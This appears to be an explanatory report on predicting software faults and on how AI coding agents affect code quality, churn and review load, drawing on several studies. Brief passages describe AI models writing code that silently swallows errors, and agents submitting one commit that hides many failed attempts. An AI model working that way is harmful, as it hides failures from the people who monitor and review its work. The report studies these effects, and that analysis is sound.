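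Shin and colleagues calculated that one engineer inspecting one flagged file a day would need more than seven years to finish. To finish in three months, a team of five would have to inspect about nine files per person per day. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their results are optimistic about how many vulnerabilities an inspection would find, because real inspections miss some. An engineer who spends less than an hour on each file would presumably miss more than one who spends a day.

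A file's history predicted vulnerabilities better than its contents did. In Firefox, the number of past changes alone was enough to identify at least 70 percent of the vulnerable files, with fewer than 25 percent false alarms, in all 80 test runs. These runs used earlier releases to predict which files would be vulnerable in later ones, so they were a stricter test than the one for Windows. In Linux, only the number of developers met the same standard on its own in most runs.

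The predictions for Firefox also got suddenly worse in two releases. Shin and colleagues suspect that one drop occurred because the model was trained on releases with few vulnerabilities and the number then jumped. They could not explain the other drop. A model trained on recent releases is likely to be least reliable when a team makes a large change to how it works, such as adopting coding agents.

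A later change can also bring back a vulnerability that someone has already fixed. *Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing* (2025) gathers 76 commits that did this. Reviewers can easily miss such a commit, because the reason for the old lines may be in a discussion from years earlier.

### Complexity or just length?

Models based on complexity alone did worst in the study of Firefox and Linux. The Firefox results suggest that this was because they mostly flagged long files. The flagged files made up 22 to 34 percent of all files but contained 74 to 85 percent of the code. An engineer who inspected them would have read at best 7 percent fewer lines than one who chose files at random, and at worst 3 percent more.

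The main objection to predicting faults from complexity is that complexity increases with length. A 2,000-line file has more branches than a 200-line file and more places for a fault, so complexity and faults would rise together even if branches did no harm. To find out whether branches matter, researchers have to compare code of the same length.

Graves and colleagues computed well over a dozen complexity measures, including the number of independent paths, the number of function calls and several formulas based on counts of operators. Nearly all of them could be predicted almost perfectly from the number of lines. Modules that were unusually complex for their length had no more faults than other modules with a similar number of changes. Eick and colleagues also concluded that size and complexity were effectively the same thing in their data.

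Complexity was a little better at predicting failures at Microsoft. Nagappan, Ball and Zeller (2006), in *Mining Metrics to Predict Component Failures*, found that complex components failed more often in five of the company's systems, but no single set of measures predicted failures best in all five. A team therefore can't assume that a limit from another project, such as "no more than ten paths per function", will indicate the same risk of failure in its own.

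These findings don't show that complexity is harmless. The modules in the telephone study averaged almost 19,000 lines, so a single tangled function hardly affects a module's total. Eick and colleagues also point out that the measures don't capture how much of the code is unnecessary. Branches that the task requires (Brooks's essential complexity) therefore count the same as needless ones. And even a short piece of code can mislead everyone who reads it if it relies on an unstated assumption.

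### Who wrote the code and who reviewed it

Code has a clear owner if one person makes most of the changes to it and can answer questions about it. In *Don't Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues measured ownership in Windows Vista and Windows 7. For each binary, they recorded the top contributor's share of the work and the number of contributors with little experience of it. Both measures were related to faults before release and failures afterwards. When they left out the contributions of inexperienced developers, their fault predictions became much worse.

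Researchers suspected that misunderstandings and inconsistent interfaces become more likely when many people contribute to a component and nobody is clearly responsible for it. If they were right, this would be useful to know, because a manager can assign an owner to a component but can't easily make it smaller.

*The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, another study from the same company, measured how complicated the organization behind each part of Windows Vista was. These measures identified failure-prone binaries better than churn, code complexity or test coverage did.

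Outside Microsoft, the link between ownership and faults is less consistent. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found the link in Vista, Firefox and the programming tool Eclipse, but its strength differed. *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foucault, Teyton and colleagues, 2015) confirmed the link in seven open-source projects, but ownership added little to predictions of faults compared with measures such as a module's size. Graves and colleagues had expected that having many developers would make a module confusing, but they found no such effect in the telephone switch. Eick and colleagues suggest that strict programming standards may have prevented it.

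Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, also point out that a large binary usually can't have a single owner, because reorganizing it around one person would violate the system's design. Ownership probably matters more in some organizations than in others, but the published results give managers little help in identifying which ones.

Counting only authors also leaves out people who know the code from reviewing it. *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) studied six releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and OpenStack, which runs cloud computing services. Between 67 and 86 percent of a module's developers had written none of its changes but had helped review 21 to 39 percent of them. Many developers who were minor contributors by authorship alone were major contributors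 when reviews were also counted.

Their most important result is that a module was more likely to have defects after release when a larger share of its reviewers lacked expertise in it. If a team handles a growing review queue by assigning whoever is free, its reviews may therefore get worse even though it still reviews every change.

The size of a change affects review in a similar way, though the evidence is indirect. In Windows, binaries with more lines per change had somewhat higher defect densities. The correlation was only 0.26, but adding lines per change to a model that already included the shares of deleted lines and changed files raised the explained variation from 69 to 77 percent. Large changes might contain more faults, or reviewers might miss more of them. We can't tell from defect counts which explanation is right, and the two call for different remedies. If reviewers miss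 more faults in large changes, smaller changes would help even if programmers made as many mistakes as before.

### Why prediction is not causation

The best model of the telephone switch shows why such results shouldn't be read as descriptions of causes. In the model, changing 200 lines at once adds 5.3 to a module's fault potential, while changing them in ten separate batches of 20 adds 30, almost six times as much. A manager who read this causally would tell programmers to save up their work and submit it in one enormous change, which is very bad advice because nobody can review such a change properly. The number of changes predicts faults in this system because of the reasons programmers there had for making many changes, and splitting up a change doesn't alter those reasons.

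Frequent changes could correlate with faults even if they didn't cause them. A difficult requirement, such as billing for calls across borders, can lead to both many changes and many mistakes. Faults also cause changes, because repairing a fault means changing the code. A module with many users gets more requests for features, and those users also find more of its faults. Shin and colleagues could count only vulnerabilities that someone had found and fixed, so a neglected file with an undiscovered vulnerability counted as safe.

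Eick and colleagues thought they had direct evidence that changing code causes faults. In their data, recent changes mattered more than old ones, and they argued that this would not happen if changes had no effect. But recent changes could predict faults without causing them. If programmers changed a module a lot last month, they are usually still building something in it, so they will probably change it a lot next month too. Those later changes may cause the faults that appear next year.

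Graves and colleagues were more cautious. They compared their models with a simple one that assumes each module will have the same share of the faults as before. The model based on the number of changes and the age of the code did slightly better than this, but the difference could have been due to chance. Only the model that gave each change a weight was clearly better.

Coding mistakes enter a program through changes, but to learn whether frequent change makes each new change more dangerous, researchers would need to deliberately vary how often code changes, for example by having some teams clean up their modules and others leave them alone. Records of ordinary work are good for deciding where to look for faults, but they are much weaker evidence that changing code less often would reduce the number of faults.

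### Which links should hold for code that AI writes

The link between reviewers' expertise and defects seems the most likely to hold for AI-generated code, at least where people still do the reviewing, because it depends on what the reviewer knows rather than who wrote the change. If anything, expertise should matter more, because a human author can answer questions from experience, while an inexperienced reviewer who asks an agent cannot easily judge the answer.

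The link with churn is more doubtful for code written by agents. Eick and colleagues list several human problems among the causes of code decay, such as time pressure, low morale, staff turnover and programmers who can't follow their colleagues' work. A person who changes the same function six times in a week may well be confused or rushed. An agent doesn't get tired, and rewriting 300 lines may be as easy for it as editing three, so high churn from an agent could reflect only that ease.

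But the same list includes imprecise requirements and a design that doesn't suit current needs, and both can affect an agent's work. Eick and colleagues also count skilled developers as inexperienced if they are new to the code. That description fits an agent fairly well, since METR compares the models it evaluates with a contractor who has never seen the project. So churn in AI-written code might still indicate a vague task or an unsuitable design, even if it no longer indicates that the programmer was tired.

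Churn may also become harder to see. Nagappan and Ball warned that if a programmer edits the same lines repeatedly before checking a file in, the history shows only the result. An agent can rewrite a function forty times, fail its tests each time, and then submit a single commit. A person's history would have shown some of those failed attempts as a series of small corrections. Relative churn in public repositories therefore measures what AI tools submit, which may be quite different from how much rework came before it.

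The number of changes should still matter, since each one is an opportunity for a mistake. The telephone switch had roughly 20 faults over two years for every thousand past changes, but that rate reflects the people, tests and procedures of one organization in the 1990s. An agent's rate could be lower or higher, though its faults might also rise in proportion to changes.

Eick and colleagues wrote that changes touching many files are hard partly because developers need to consult coworkers about unfamiliar files. An AI agent can search all the files itself, so writing a change may no longer take much more effort when it touches more files. However, a reviewer still has to understand every file the change touches.

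Complexity measures have the same problem with AI-written code as with human-written code. If AI-written files are both longer and more complex than human ones, their complexity may add no information beyond their length, so a comparison is of little use unless it adjusts for length.

Ownership measures could become misleading if agents write much of the code. An agent that makes 95 percent of the commits to a component would count as its strong and experienced owner under the measure Bird and colleagues applied to people. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (Koana, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes ownership as crucial for accountability and knowledge sharing as well as for quality, but an agent's commits don't by themselves provide accountability or spread knowledge. It would be more useful to count the people who have read enough of the component to explain it, but commit records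 don't contain that information.

Graves and colleagues thought that older code in the telephone switch had fewer faults because code that survives for a long time is likely to be well written. This raises a problem for the idea of having agents rewrite programs instead of maintaining them, because a team that replaces its program every month never has code more than a month old.

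## What public repositories show about AI-written code

Studies of AI-written code in public repositories seem to contradict each other. Projects that adopted one popular AI tool ended up with 30 percent more warnings and 42 percent more complexity than expected. In another sample, agent-written files received fewer later changes than human-written ones. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted and what they compared it with.

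### How researchers find AI-written code

A project's history records who submitted a change, but not whether a person or a machine wrote it, so researchers rely on the marks that AI tools leave. Two researchers in the study by Liu and colleagues tried to check 100 marked commits by hand. They confirmed 99 and couldn't check the last because its repository had disappeared. A mark is therefore strong evidence that an AI tool took part, though a person may also have edited the code.

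The projects in such a sample are not typical. Liu and colleagues began with 587,118 candidate repositories, of which 12,770 had at least 100 stars (bookmarks from other GitHub users), and analysed 6,299. The star requirement removes homework and abandoned experiments, but it probably also removes many small projects where nobody reviews what the AI writes.

Other researchers use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents. *VeeReview* (2026) reports that it contains 932,791 pull requests in 116,211 repositories. Two of the studies below use AIDev pull requests from the same period, December 2024 to July 2025, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between studies of independent samples.

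Estimates of how much code AI writes also depend on where researchers look. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' work, found AI assistance in a quarter of all commits. Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026) puts AI-generated code at 1.9 percent of companies' production code. Both could be right, because production code includes code from earlier decades, while commits contain only recent changes. Antipov's *Доля коммитов с участием нейросетей на GitHub выросла в десять раз* (2026) reports that the share of GitHub commits with AI involvement rose tenfold in a year.

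### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent that can edit many files and run commands. Teams can store instructions for the agent in a file in their repository, and the file's first commit gives an approximate adoption date. The study identified 806 projects with at least 10 stars that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. Most were small, and half had at most three contributors.

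They compared these with 1,380 projects that had no such file. They aimed to match each adopter with up to three projects in the same programming language that had a similar history of activity over the previous six months, so a fast-growing project was compared mainly with other fast-growing projects.

The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much the two groups change. Suppose a project has 200 warnings when it adopts Cursor and 300 a few months later, while similar projects without Cursor go from 200 to 230. The adopter would probably have reached about 230 without Cursor, so the estimated effect is the increase from 230 to 300, or about 30 percent.

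In the full calculation, a regression uses only months without Cursor to estimate each project's usual level, the general trend, and the influence of factors such as the number of contributors. He and colleagues then predict what each adopter's figures would have been without Cursor:

effect = average of (log of actual value − log of predicted value)

For complexity, the effect was 0.348. Since e^0.348 is 1.416, complexity was 41.6 percent higher than predicted.

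The comparison assumes that both groups of projects would have developed in parallel without Cursor. Their trends showed no detectable difference in the months before adoption, which gives that assumption some support. But a team might adopt Cursor because it is about to build something large, and it would then have written some of the extra code anyway. Matching projects on past activity can't account for such a plan.

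In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Over the whole period after adoption, lines added were up 28.6 percent, but the number of commits hardly changed. The increases in warnings (30.3 percent) and complexity lasted.

Both measures are totals for the whole codebase, so they normally rise as a project grows. He and colleagues built a second model to separate the effect of Cursor from the effect of size. It relates each month's total to the previous month's total, the codebase's size, the lines added that month and whether the project had adopted Cursor. In this model, a codebase that is 10 percent larger has about 8 percent more warnings. Cursor itself has no detectable effect on warnings, but complexity is still about 9 percent higher with it.

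He et al. conclude that Cursor led to more warnings mainly by helping people write more code, so a project that grew as fast without it would have had about as many. But growth doesn't fully explain the extra complexity, and they take this as strong evidence that the AI-written code was harder to follow.

However, the two models are hard to reconcile. The second holds the previous month's complexity fixed, so its 9 percent mostly reflects the immediate effect and isn't directly comparable with the 41.6 percent. The direction of the effect on complexity is more certain than its size. He and colleagues also list lines of code as a control in both models, so size alone can't explain why the results for warnings differ.

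More complex code was also followed by less new code the next month. But this can't be the main reason the early gain faded, because by He and colleagues' estimates, complexity would have had to rise by about 300 percent, or warnings by about 500 percent, to cancel Cursor's effect on output. They suspect that many people tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. In months when people were still editing Cursor's instructions, output remained higher.

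The study measures what Cursor adds to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, rather than comparing projects that use AI with projects that don't. Among the Cursor adopters, 382 showed signs of other AI tools, mostly GitHub Copilot, and projects in the comparison group may have used such tools without leaving a trace. The study ends in August 2025, when METR measured a time horizon of little more than two hours for GPT-5.

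### Warnings in AI-authored commits

Liu and colleagues looked at individual commits instead of whole projects. They ran static analysis on the files in 302,579 AI-authored commits, before and after each commit. They counted a warning as introduced if it appeared only afterwards and on a line the commit had changed.

The researchers found 484,366 issues introduced by AI-written code. Of these, 89.3 percent were code smells, 6.0 percent were possible errors in program behavior, and 4.7 percent were security patterns. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 issues and found that about 86 percent were real.

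The issues came from only 27,677 commits, or 9.1 percent of the total, which averaged more than 17 issues each. The possible errors were even more concentrated, with 28,931 of them in 1,650 commits. More than four fifths were undefined names, like the missing constant in Intel's camera software. A team could catch many of them by blocking any change that triggers the undefined-name warning.

The study has no human baseline, so the 9.1 percent doesn't show whether AI writes worse code than people do. Programmers working on the same files without AI might have introduced issues in 5 percent of their commits or in 15 percent. Liu and colleagues explain that they couldn't construct a reliable baseline because commits without an AI mark may still contain AI-written code.

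The closest substitute is to compare the issues AI commits introduced with those they fixed. They introduced 432,748 code smells and fixed 439,817, a small net improvement. They introduced about one and a half times as many security patterns as they fixed. A growing project adds more code than it deletes, so it normally introduces somewhat more issues than it fixes, and the result for code smells is better than one might expect. But "fixed" means only that the warning disappeared. An agent that deletes an untidy function and writes an equally untidy replacement still counts as having fixed the old smells.

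Liu and colleagues also found that 22.7 percent of the 464,900 issues they could trace were still present in their project's latest version. Again, they counted an issue as resolved if its code had been deleted or rewritten, so people deliberately repaired less than the remaining 77.3 percent.

The survival rate hardly depended on age, at 21.3 percent for issues less than three months old and 22.8 percent for those more than nine months old. If people were working steadily through the backlog, far fewer of the old issues should have survived. Perhaps teams fix most issues within days and then leave the rest alone, though older commits may also differ from newer ones in other ways. Individual cases vary a lot. A maintainer of Stirling-PDF, a document editor, removed an unused variable the day after Claude introduced it, while an undefined name in the web-scraping tool Firecrawl lasted 42 days.

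This doesn't show that AI-introduced issues last unusually long. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work by Tufano and colleagues, who found that code smells in human-written software can also persist for a long time.

### Reverts and later repairs

Warnings are only a rough sign of trouble. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) looks at what happened to changes after projects accepted them. It covers 37,623 pull requests, 33,596 by five agents and 4,027 by people, and follows the merged ones for 90 days. The merge rates below come from Kraishan's counts.

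| Author | Merged | Median lines changed | Revert recorded within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| People | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain. Kraishan concludes that a team's choice of agent matters more than whether it uses one.

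That conclusion depends on how Kraishan detected reverts. For each merged pull request, Kraishan's program took the file with the most changes, collected all commits to that file over the next 90 days, and looked for commit messages that resembled a revert. Kraishan does not describe checking whether such a commit undid that pull request.

Suppose an agent corrects the delivery fee in the online shop's checkout file. Six weeks later, a programmer adds a banner to the same file, breaks the page and reverts the banner. The method Kraishan describes would count the agent's correction as reverted, although it is still there and working.

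Such mistakes could be common in busy files. If 1 percent of all commits are reverts, a file with 5 later commits has about a 5 percent chance of at least one revert, and a file with 20 has about an 18 percent chance. The recorded rates could then differ between agents only because some work on busier files. Kraishan acknowledges that the method also misses bad changes that someone rewrites without a revert. A stricter count could match each revert to the commit it undid, because Git's revert command normally writes that commit's identifier into the message.

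Differences between projects might explain Codex's low revert rate. Some teams routinely revert a bad change, while others correct it with a new one. If Codex is more popular with teams that rarely revert, its rate will look low even if its code is no better. The human pull requests all come from 810 repositories, which also contain 9,750 agent pull requests. The revert figures cover 23,248 agent pull requests, so at least 58 percent of those come from projects outside the human sample. File activity doesn't explain the low rate, since the files Codex changed had slightly more later commits than those people changed.

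Kraishan also calculated churn as the number of later commits to the most-changed file for every 100 lines in the pull request. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people. Most of that gap comes from dividing by the size of the pull request. With a typical Claude Code change of 495 lines, 0.5 corresponds to about 2.5 later commits, and with a typical human change of 52 lines, 5.3 corresponds to about 2.8. When Kraishan compared the undivided counts, the difference was negligible.

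A second measure in the study is security smells, text patterns that often indicate a weakness, such as a password written into the code. At least one appeared in 2.9 percent of agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of people's. The rate for Claude Code was 9.5 percent, but its changes were much larger, so they had more chances to match a pattern. Per line, the differences between agents and people were negligible. None of these matches is a confirmed vulnerability.

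Tracing individual lines can link faults to changes more closely. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (2026) collects commits whose messages contain words such as "bug", "crash" or "fix", then uses the SZZ algorithm to trace the repaired lines back to the commits that introduced them. Agents' pull requests contained a slightly smaller proportion of these bug-inducing commits than people's did.

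This method also makes errors. A commit that fixes a spelling mistake may count as a bug fix, and when the fault is a missing check, there may be no faulty line to trace. But reverting the banner wouldn't count against the delivery fee change unless the two changes shared lines. So the small difference in agents' favor is better evidence than the revert rates are that the agents' accepted changes were about as sound as people's.

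### Who changes agent-written files later

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) followed files instead of pull requests. It compared 508 files that agents created in 100 popular repositories with 508 files that people created in the same repositories over the same period. Because both groups come from the same projects, differences in teams' habits matter much less than in Kraishan's comparison.

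In the first month, the agent-written files received about half as many commits as the human-written ones. The gap narrowed from the fourth month on. Over the whole period, at least six months for every file, the agent-written files averaged 3.0 later commits and the human-written ones 3.3.

The kinds of change differed more. Bug fixes made up 11.7 percent of commits to agent-written files and 16.8 percent of commits to human-written files, while new features made up 21.8 and 15.1 percent. Sawada and colleagues suggest that the agents' code may have worked but covered too few of the requirements, so people had to extend it. The program that sorted the commits is right only about 78 percent of the time, so small differences between categories mean little.

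They also warn that infrequent changes don't prove that code is good. People may avoid a file because they don't understand it, or the program may rarely use it. In the telephone switch that Eick and colleagues studied, old code that nobody had changed tended to be reliable, but those modules had been in service for years, whereas an unchanged six-month-old file may simply be untested.

The most important result for oversight is that people made 83 percent of the later commits to agent-written files, so they still had to understand the code well enough to change it. The true share is probably lower, because Sawada and colleagues identified agents by their account names. If a programmer committed an agent's edit under their own name, it counted as human. The study also had to leave out Codex, which doesn't appear as the author of its commits.

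### GitClear's figures on churn and duplication

GitClear has tracked how people write code since before coding agents were common. Its latest analysis, with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev, duplication rose by 81 percent over that time, while moved code fell by 70 percent. Programmers often move code when they turn repeated passages into a shared function, so GitClear takes the drop as a sign that they reuse less code. Changes to code that nobody had touched for a year fell by 74 percent.

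Duplication matters for checking because a correction to one copy has to be made in all the others, as with the three copies of the online shop's free-delivery threshold. GitClear's chief executive, William Harding, told LeadDev that the rise in duplication had slowed in the latest data and that churn had increased only somewhat.

These trends have no comparison group. AI use grew between 2023 and 2026, but teams also changed in other ways. For instance, if AI made it easier to start new projects, a larger share of programming would be on code too new to need tidying. That could partly explain a fall in work on old code.

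The third trend, a 47 percent increase in code that suppresses errors without dealing with their cause, is easier to connect to AI. Harding explains that AI models tend to write code that never visibly fails, however unlikely the input. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method. The most frequent issue in the AI-authored commits they studied was code that catches every kind of error at once, with 41,374 cases.

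This habit of catching errors and continuing makes running software harder to monitor. If a shop's voucher service stops responding, a crash at the checkout sets off an alarm, but code that carries on without the discount alerts nobody, and customers pay too much until one of them complains.

GitClear has also measured AI use directly. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) used records from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code to sort 2,172 developer-weeks in commercial teams by how much AI the developer had used. Churn here means lines that a developer rewrites or deletes almost immediately after writing them.

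| Per week | No AI use | Regular AI use | Ratio reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churned lines | 9 | 87 | 9.4 |
| Copied and pasted lines | – | – | 4.1 |
| Minutes of colleagues' review time | 133 | 416 | 3.1 |
| Overall output | – | – | 4.2 |

Duplication and review time grew no faster than output, while churn grew more than twice as fast as output. But the regular AI users differed from the non-users in many ways. Harding thinks the regular users were more often senior engineers or startup employees, and that people use AI more in weeks when they are already working intensively.

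Harding tested this by comparing regular users' output with their own output a year earlier. It had risen by only about 25 percent, so most of the fourfold gap came from existing differences between the two groups. The report gives no such comparison for churn. The 9.4 figure therefore still includes those differences, and AI's effect on any one person's churn could be far smaller. The report's summary is wrong to quote it beside the 25 percent as if both came from the same comparison.

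### Why the results differ

| Study | What it counts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Totals for a whole project | Similar projects without Cursor files |
| Liu and colleagues | New warnings in each commit | None |
| Kraishan | Later events in one file per pull request | Human pull requests, partly from other projects |
| Sawada and colleagues | Later commits to each new file | Human-written files in the same projects |
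| Harding | Lines per developer per week | Developers who don't use AI |

Some of the apparent contradictions come from comparing rates with totals. If a project goes from 10 reverts in 100 changes to 12 in 150, its revert rate falls, but the team has more failures to deal with. Similarly, a project can accumulate more warnings after adopting Cursor because it has more code, even if AI-written code has no more warnings per line than human-written code.

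Measured churn depends on when researchers start counting. Harding counts lines that a developer rewrites or deletes soon after writing them, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Kraishan counts only changes made after a project has accepted the code, as do Sawada and colleagues. If an agent commits five versions of a function in one afternoon and the team merges the last, the first four can count as churn in Harding's study but not in the other two. If the final version is good, the earlier attempts used computing time but little human effort.

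The figures for duplication differ for similar reasons. He and colleagues found a rise of 7 percent, too small to distinguish from chance, while GitClear found one of 81 percent. GitClear counts five repeated lines as a duplicate. The tool that He and colleagues used usually requires ten repeated statements or 100 repeated tokens (words and symbols), so it misses many short copies. It also measures the whole codebase, while GitClear measures changed code. For example, if 5 percent of a project's existing code is duplicated and new code makes up a tenth of the total, raising the duplicated share of the new code from 5 to 9 percent is an 80 percent increase. The share for the whole project rises only from 5 to 5.4 percent.

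The size of changes can also affect how tools rank. Liu and colleagues found the fewest issues per commit for Devin (0.89) and the most for Claude (1.95), while Devin had the most reverts in Kraishan's data. A commit that adds 500 lines has more room for issues than one that adds 50, so a ranking per commit may mostly reflect how much each tool writes at once. The size comparison also depends on the measure. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that the median pull request had one commit when written by an agent and two when written by a person, but in Kraishan's sample the typical agent pull request changed more lines. In Alenezi's simulation, AI-written changes are assumed to be 50 percent longer than human-written ones, whereas Kraishan's medians range from 17 percent longer for Devin to more than nine times as long for Claude Code.

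People also choose which tasks to give to an agent. Kraishan acknowledges that they may assign it small, well-defined ones, which would make its code look better than on a random task. Acceptance rates show how much the selection matters. Across all tasks, projects merged 76.8 percent of agents' pull requests and 82.8 percent of people's, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*. But *VeeReview* cites a 46.4 percent rejection rate for agents' proposed fixes. Rates differ even for a single tool. Projects accepted 83.8 percent of Claude Code's pull requests in a sample cited by He and colleagues, compared with 59 percent in Kraishan's.

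Later results such as the revert rate cover only merged changes. In Kraishan's sample, projects rejected or left open more than half of Copilot's pull requests, presumably including many of the worst. A normal revert rate is therefore compatible with a much heavier burden on reviewers, and may even be the result of their work.

All these periods are short. Ninety days is long enough to discover a crash at the checkout but not to learn whether a design can accommodate new requirements. In the telephone switch, changes gradually came to involve more files over seven years. A coding agent will probably be out of use before researchers have seven years of data on it.

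Hidden AI use makes AI-written and human-written code look more alike than they are. Suppose AI-written code has 14 warnings per thousand lines and human-written code has 10. If 42 percent of the supposedly human code also came from AI, the average share that Sonar's respondents estimated for 2025, that code would average 11.7 warnings, and the measured gap would be 2.3 instead of 4. Any advantage of AI-written code would shrink in the same way. Small differences, such as the one in bug-inducing commits, could therefore be larger than measured, and the problem gets worse as more people use AI.

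Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, propose a way to avoid both hidden AI use and differences between the tasks given to people and to agents. Their paper is a registered report, a plan that researchers publish before they have results. They will collect problems that programmers solved before January 2021, when almost nobody used AI to write code. For each problem, they will restore the project to its state before the fix and give an agent the original description, so that it does the same task in the same code as the programmer did. They will then compare the two solutions.

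The design has its own weaknesses. The projects are well known, so the models may have seen the human solutions during training, even though the agent can't look them up in the project's history. The agent will also work without the programmer who would normally correct it or the reviewer who might reject the result. The comparison can therefore show what agents write, but not how much of it would enter a team's codebase after review.

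## What company records and developer surveys show about code review

A public repository shows when a project accepted a change, but it shows little about how much work the review took or whether users got new software sooner. Companies have better records, and many pay an analytics firm to combine data from their code repositories, task lists and calendars. Economists can use this data to see what changes inside a company after it adopts AI. Surveys can cover what the records leave out, such as whether reviewers still read code carefully.

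### Comparing firms that adopted agents at different times

Chen and Stratton, two economists at Harvard, used records from the analytics company Jellyfish. The records cover coding, meetings, progress on tasks and the use of three AI tools: GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Jellyfish checked their manuscript for confidential information but not for scientific content.

The study uses a staggered version of difference-in-differences, which He and colleagues also used for Cursor. Firms that have not yet adopted agents serve as the comparison for firms that have. Suppose one firm gives its programmers agents in March and a similar firm does so in November. Through October, the second firm shows how the first would probably have developed without agents. From November on, the second firm has agents too, so it can no longer serve as a comparison.

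As with Cursor, the main weakness is that firms may adopt the tool just when they are about to write more code anyway. Chen and Stratton argue that the time firms spend on security checks, legal approval and small pilots before buying such a tool varies for reasons unrelated to their growth. That is plausible for differences of a few months, but less so for a firm that rushed the purchase through. The comparison also gets harder as agents spread, because the few firms still without them are probably unusual.

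Each estimate is an average over a whole firm, including engineers who rarely use the tool, so the effect is probably larger on a team that leaves most of its coding to agents.

### More code, and a little more finished work

*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports results from the 14 November 2026 version, which covers 720,542 engineers. The table compares them with results from the August version. The percentages are estimated effects of adopting coding agents.

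| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| End of the records | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code added | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |

An issue is a task in Jira, a program that teams use to track their work. It counts as resolved when the code for it goes into use, so resolved issues are a much better measure of finished work than lines of code. The count would still understate output if issues had become bigger. Chen and Stratton tested this by training a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

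Finished work therefore rose by about a third as much as code did. In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out an increase in finished work of more than 12 percent, but the November estimate is slightly above that limit. The newer records cover five more months, during which agents improved. This may explain the difference, but the set of firms also changed. The August result is now out of date as evidence that agents add no finished work.

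An even earlier version covered 500 companies, and Jellyfish wrote in its announcement that pull requests were moving through its customers' pipelines faster. The later results for agents show slower approval, so findings from when developers used line-completion tools are a poor guide to the effects of agents. Those older tools had almost no effect on resolved issues in the November version.

Other data also show that gains in coding don't fully reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces but no increase in total usage. According to MIT Sloan, they concluded that many of the extra apps have few or no users. Faster review wouldn't make people use an app they don't want, so a gap between code and output is not enough to show that review is the bottleneck. The time that reviews take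 is better evidence.

### Why approval takes longer

After firms adopted agents, the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1 percent. Pull requests waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer, and the review then took 58.5 percent longer. The total rose by less than either part, presumably because Chen and Stratton estimated each effect separately. Reviewers also wrote 38.6 percent more comments per change.

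The simple queue formula predicts a far longer delay. For a team that can review 10 changes a day, a 35.7 percent rise in arrivals, from 7 to 9.5 a day, would make the mean time to approval six times as long. The increase would be as small as 56 percent only if the team started out half busy, with 5 arrivals a day. Some teams may have had that much slack, but firms more likely added review capacity. Chen and Stratton estimate that labor spent on coding fell by 22.7 percent and labor spent on review rose by 43.4 percent. If the total time spent on both stayed the same, review went from about a third of it to about half.

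But the extra labor raises capacity in the formula by 43.4 percent, which more than offsets the 35.7 percent increase in arrivals, so the mean time should have fallen by 38 percent. Something other than the number of changes must be slowing approval.

One possible explanation is lower-quality drafts. Chen and Stratton found that a larger share of changes needed revision. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated and so a weak source, reports that requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled in the August version while the size of pull requests stayed flat. The November figures also show little change in size, with 44 percent more lines spread over 35.7 percent more pull requests, or about 6 percent more lines in each.

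Each returned draft adds a round of review. If reviewers used to send back one draft in ten and now send back one in five, and they send back revised drafts as often as first drafts, the average change needs 1.25 rounds instead of 1.11. With 35.7 percent more changes, the total number of rounds rises by 53 percent, which is more than the increase in review labor. Each extra round also has to wait for the author to revise the draft, and the author may have started on something else.

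The second candidate is a shortage of people who know the code. In 82.8 percent of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. That is reassuring, because modules in Qt and OpenStack had more defects when more of their reviewers lacked expertise. But it also means a team can't send each change to whoever is free.

In a simple calculation, two reviewers can each handle 5 changes a day. If 7 changes arrive each day and either reviewer can take any of them, the mean time to approval is 0.39 days. It rises to 0.67 days if each can review only their own half of the code. With 9.5 changes a day, the mean is 2.1 days if either reviewer can take any change and 4 days if the code is split. Hiring a third reviewer helps very little until that person has learned the code, which takes up the other two reviewers' time.

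In the most extreme case, approval depends on one person. Pipeline Mag quotes a junior engineer from Chen and Stratton's interviews who could make commits quickly, but only one senior colleague had permission to approve them and did so about once a week. Even with nothing else in the queue, a change would wait three or four days on average.

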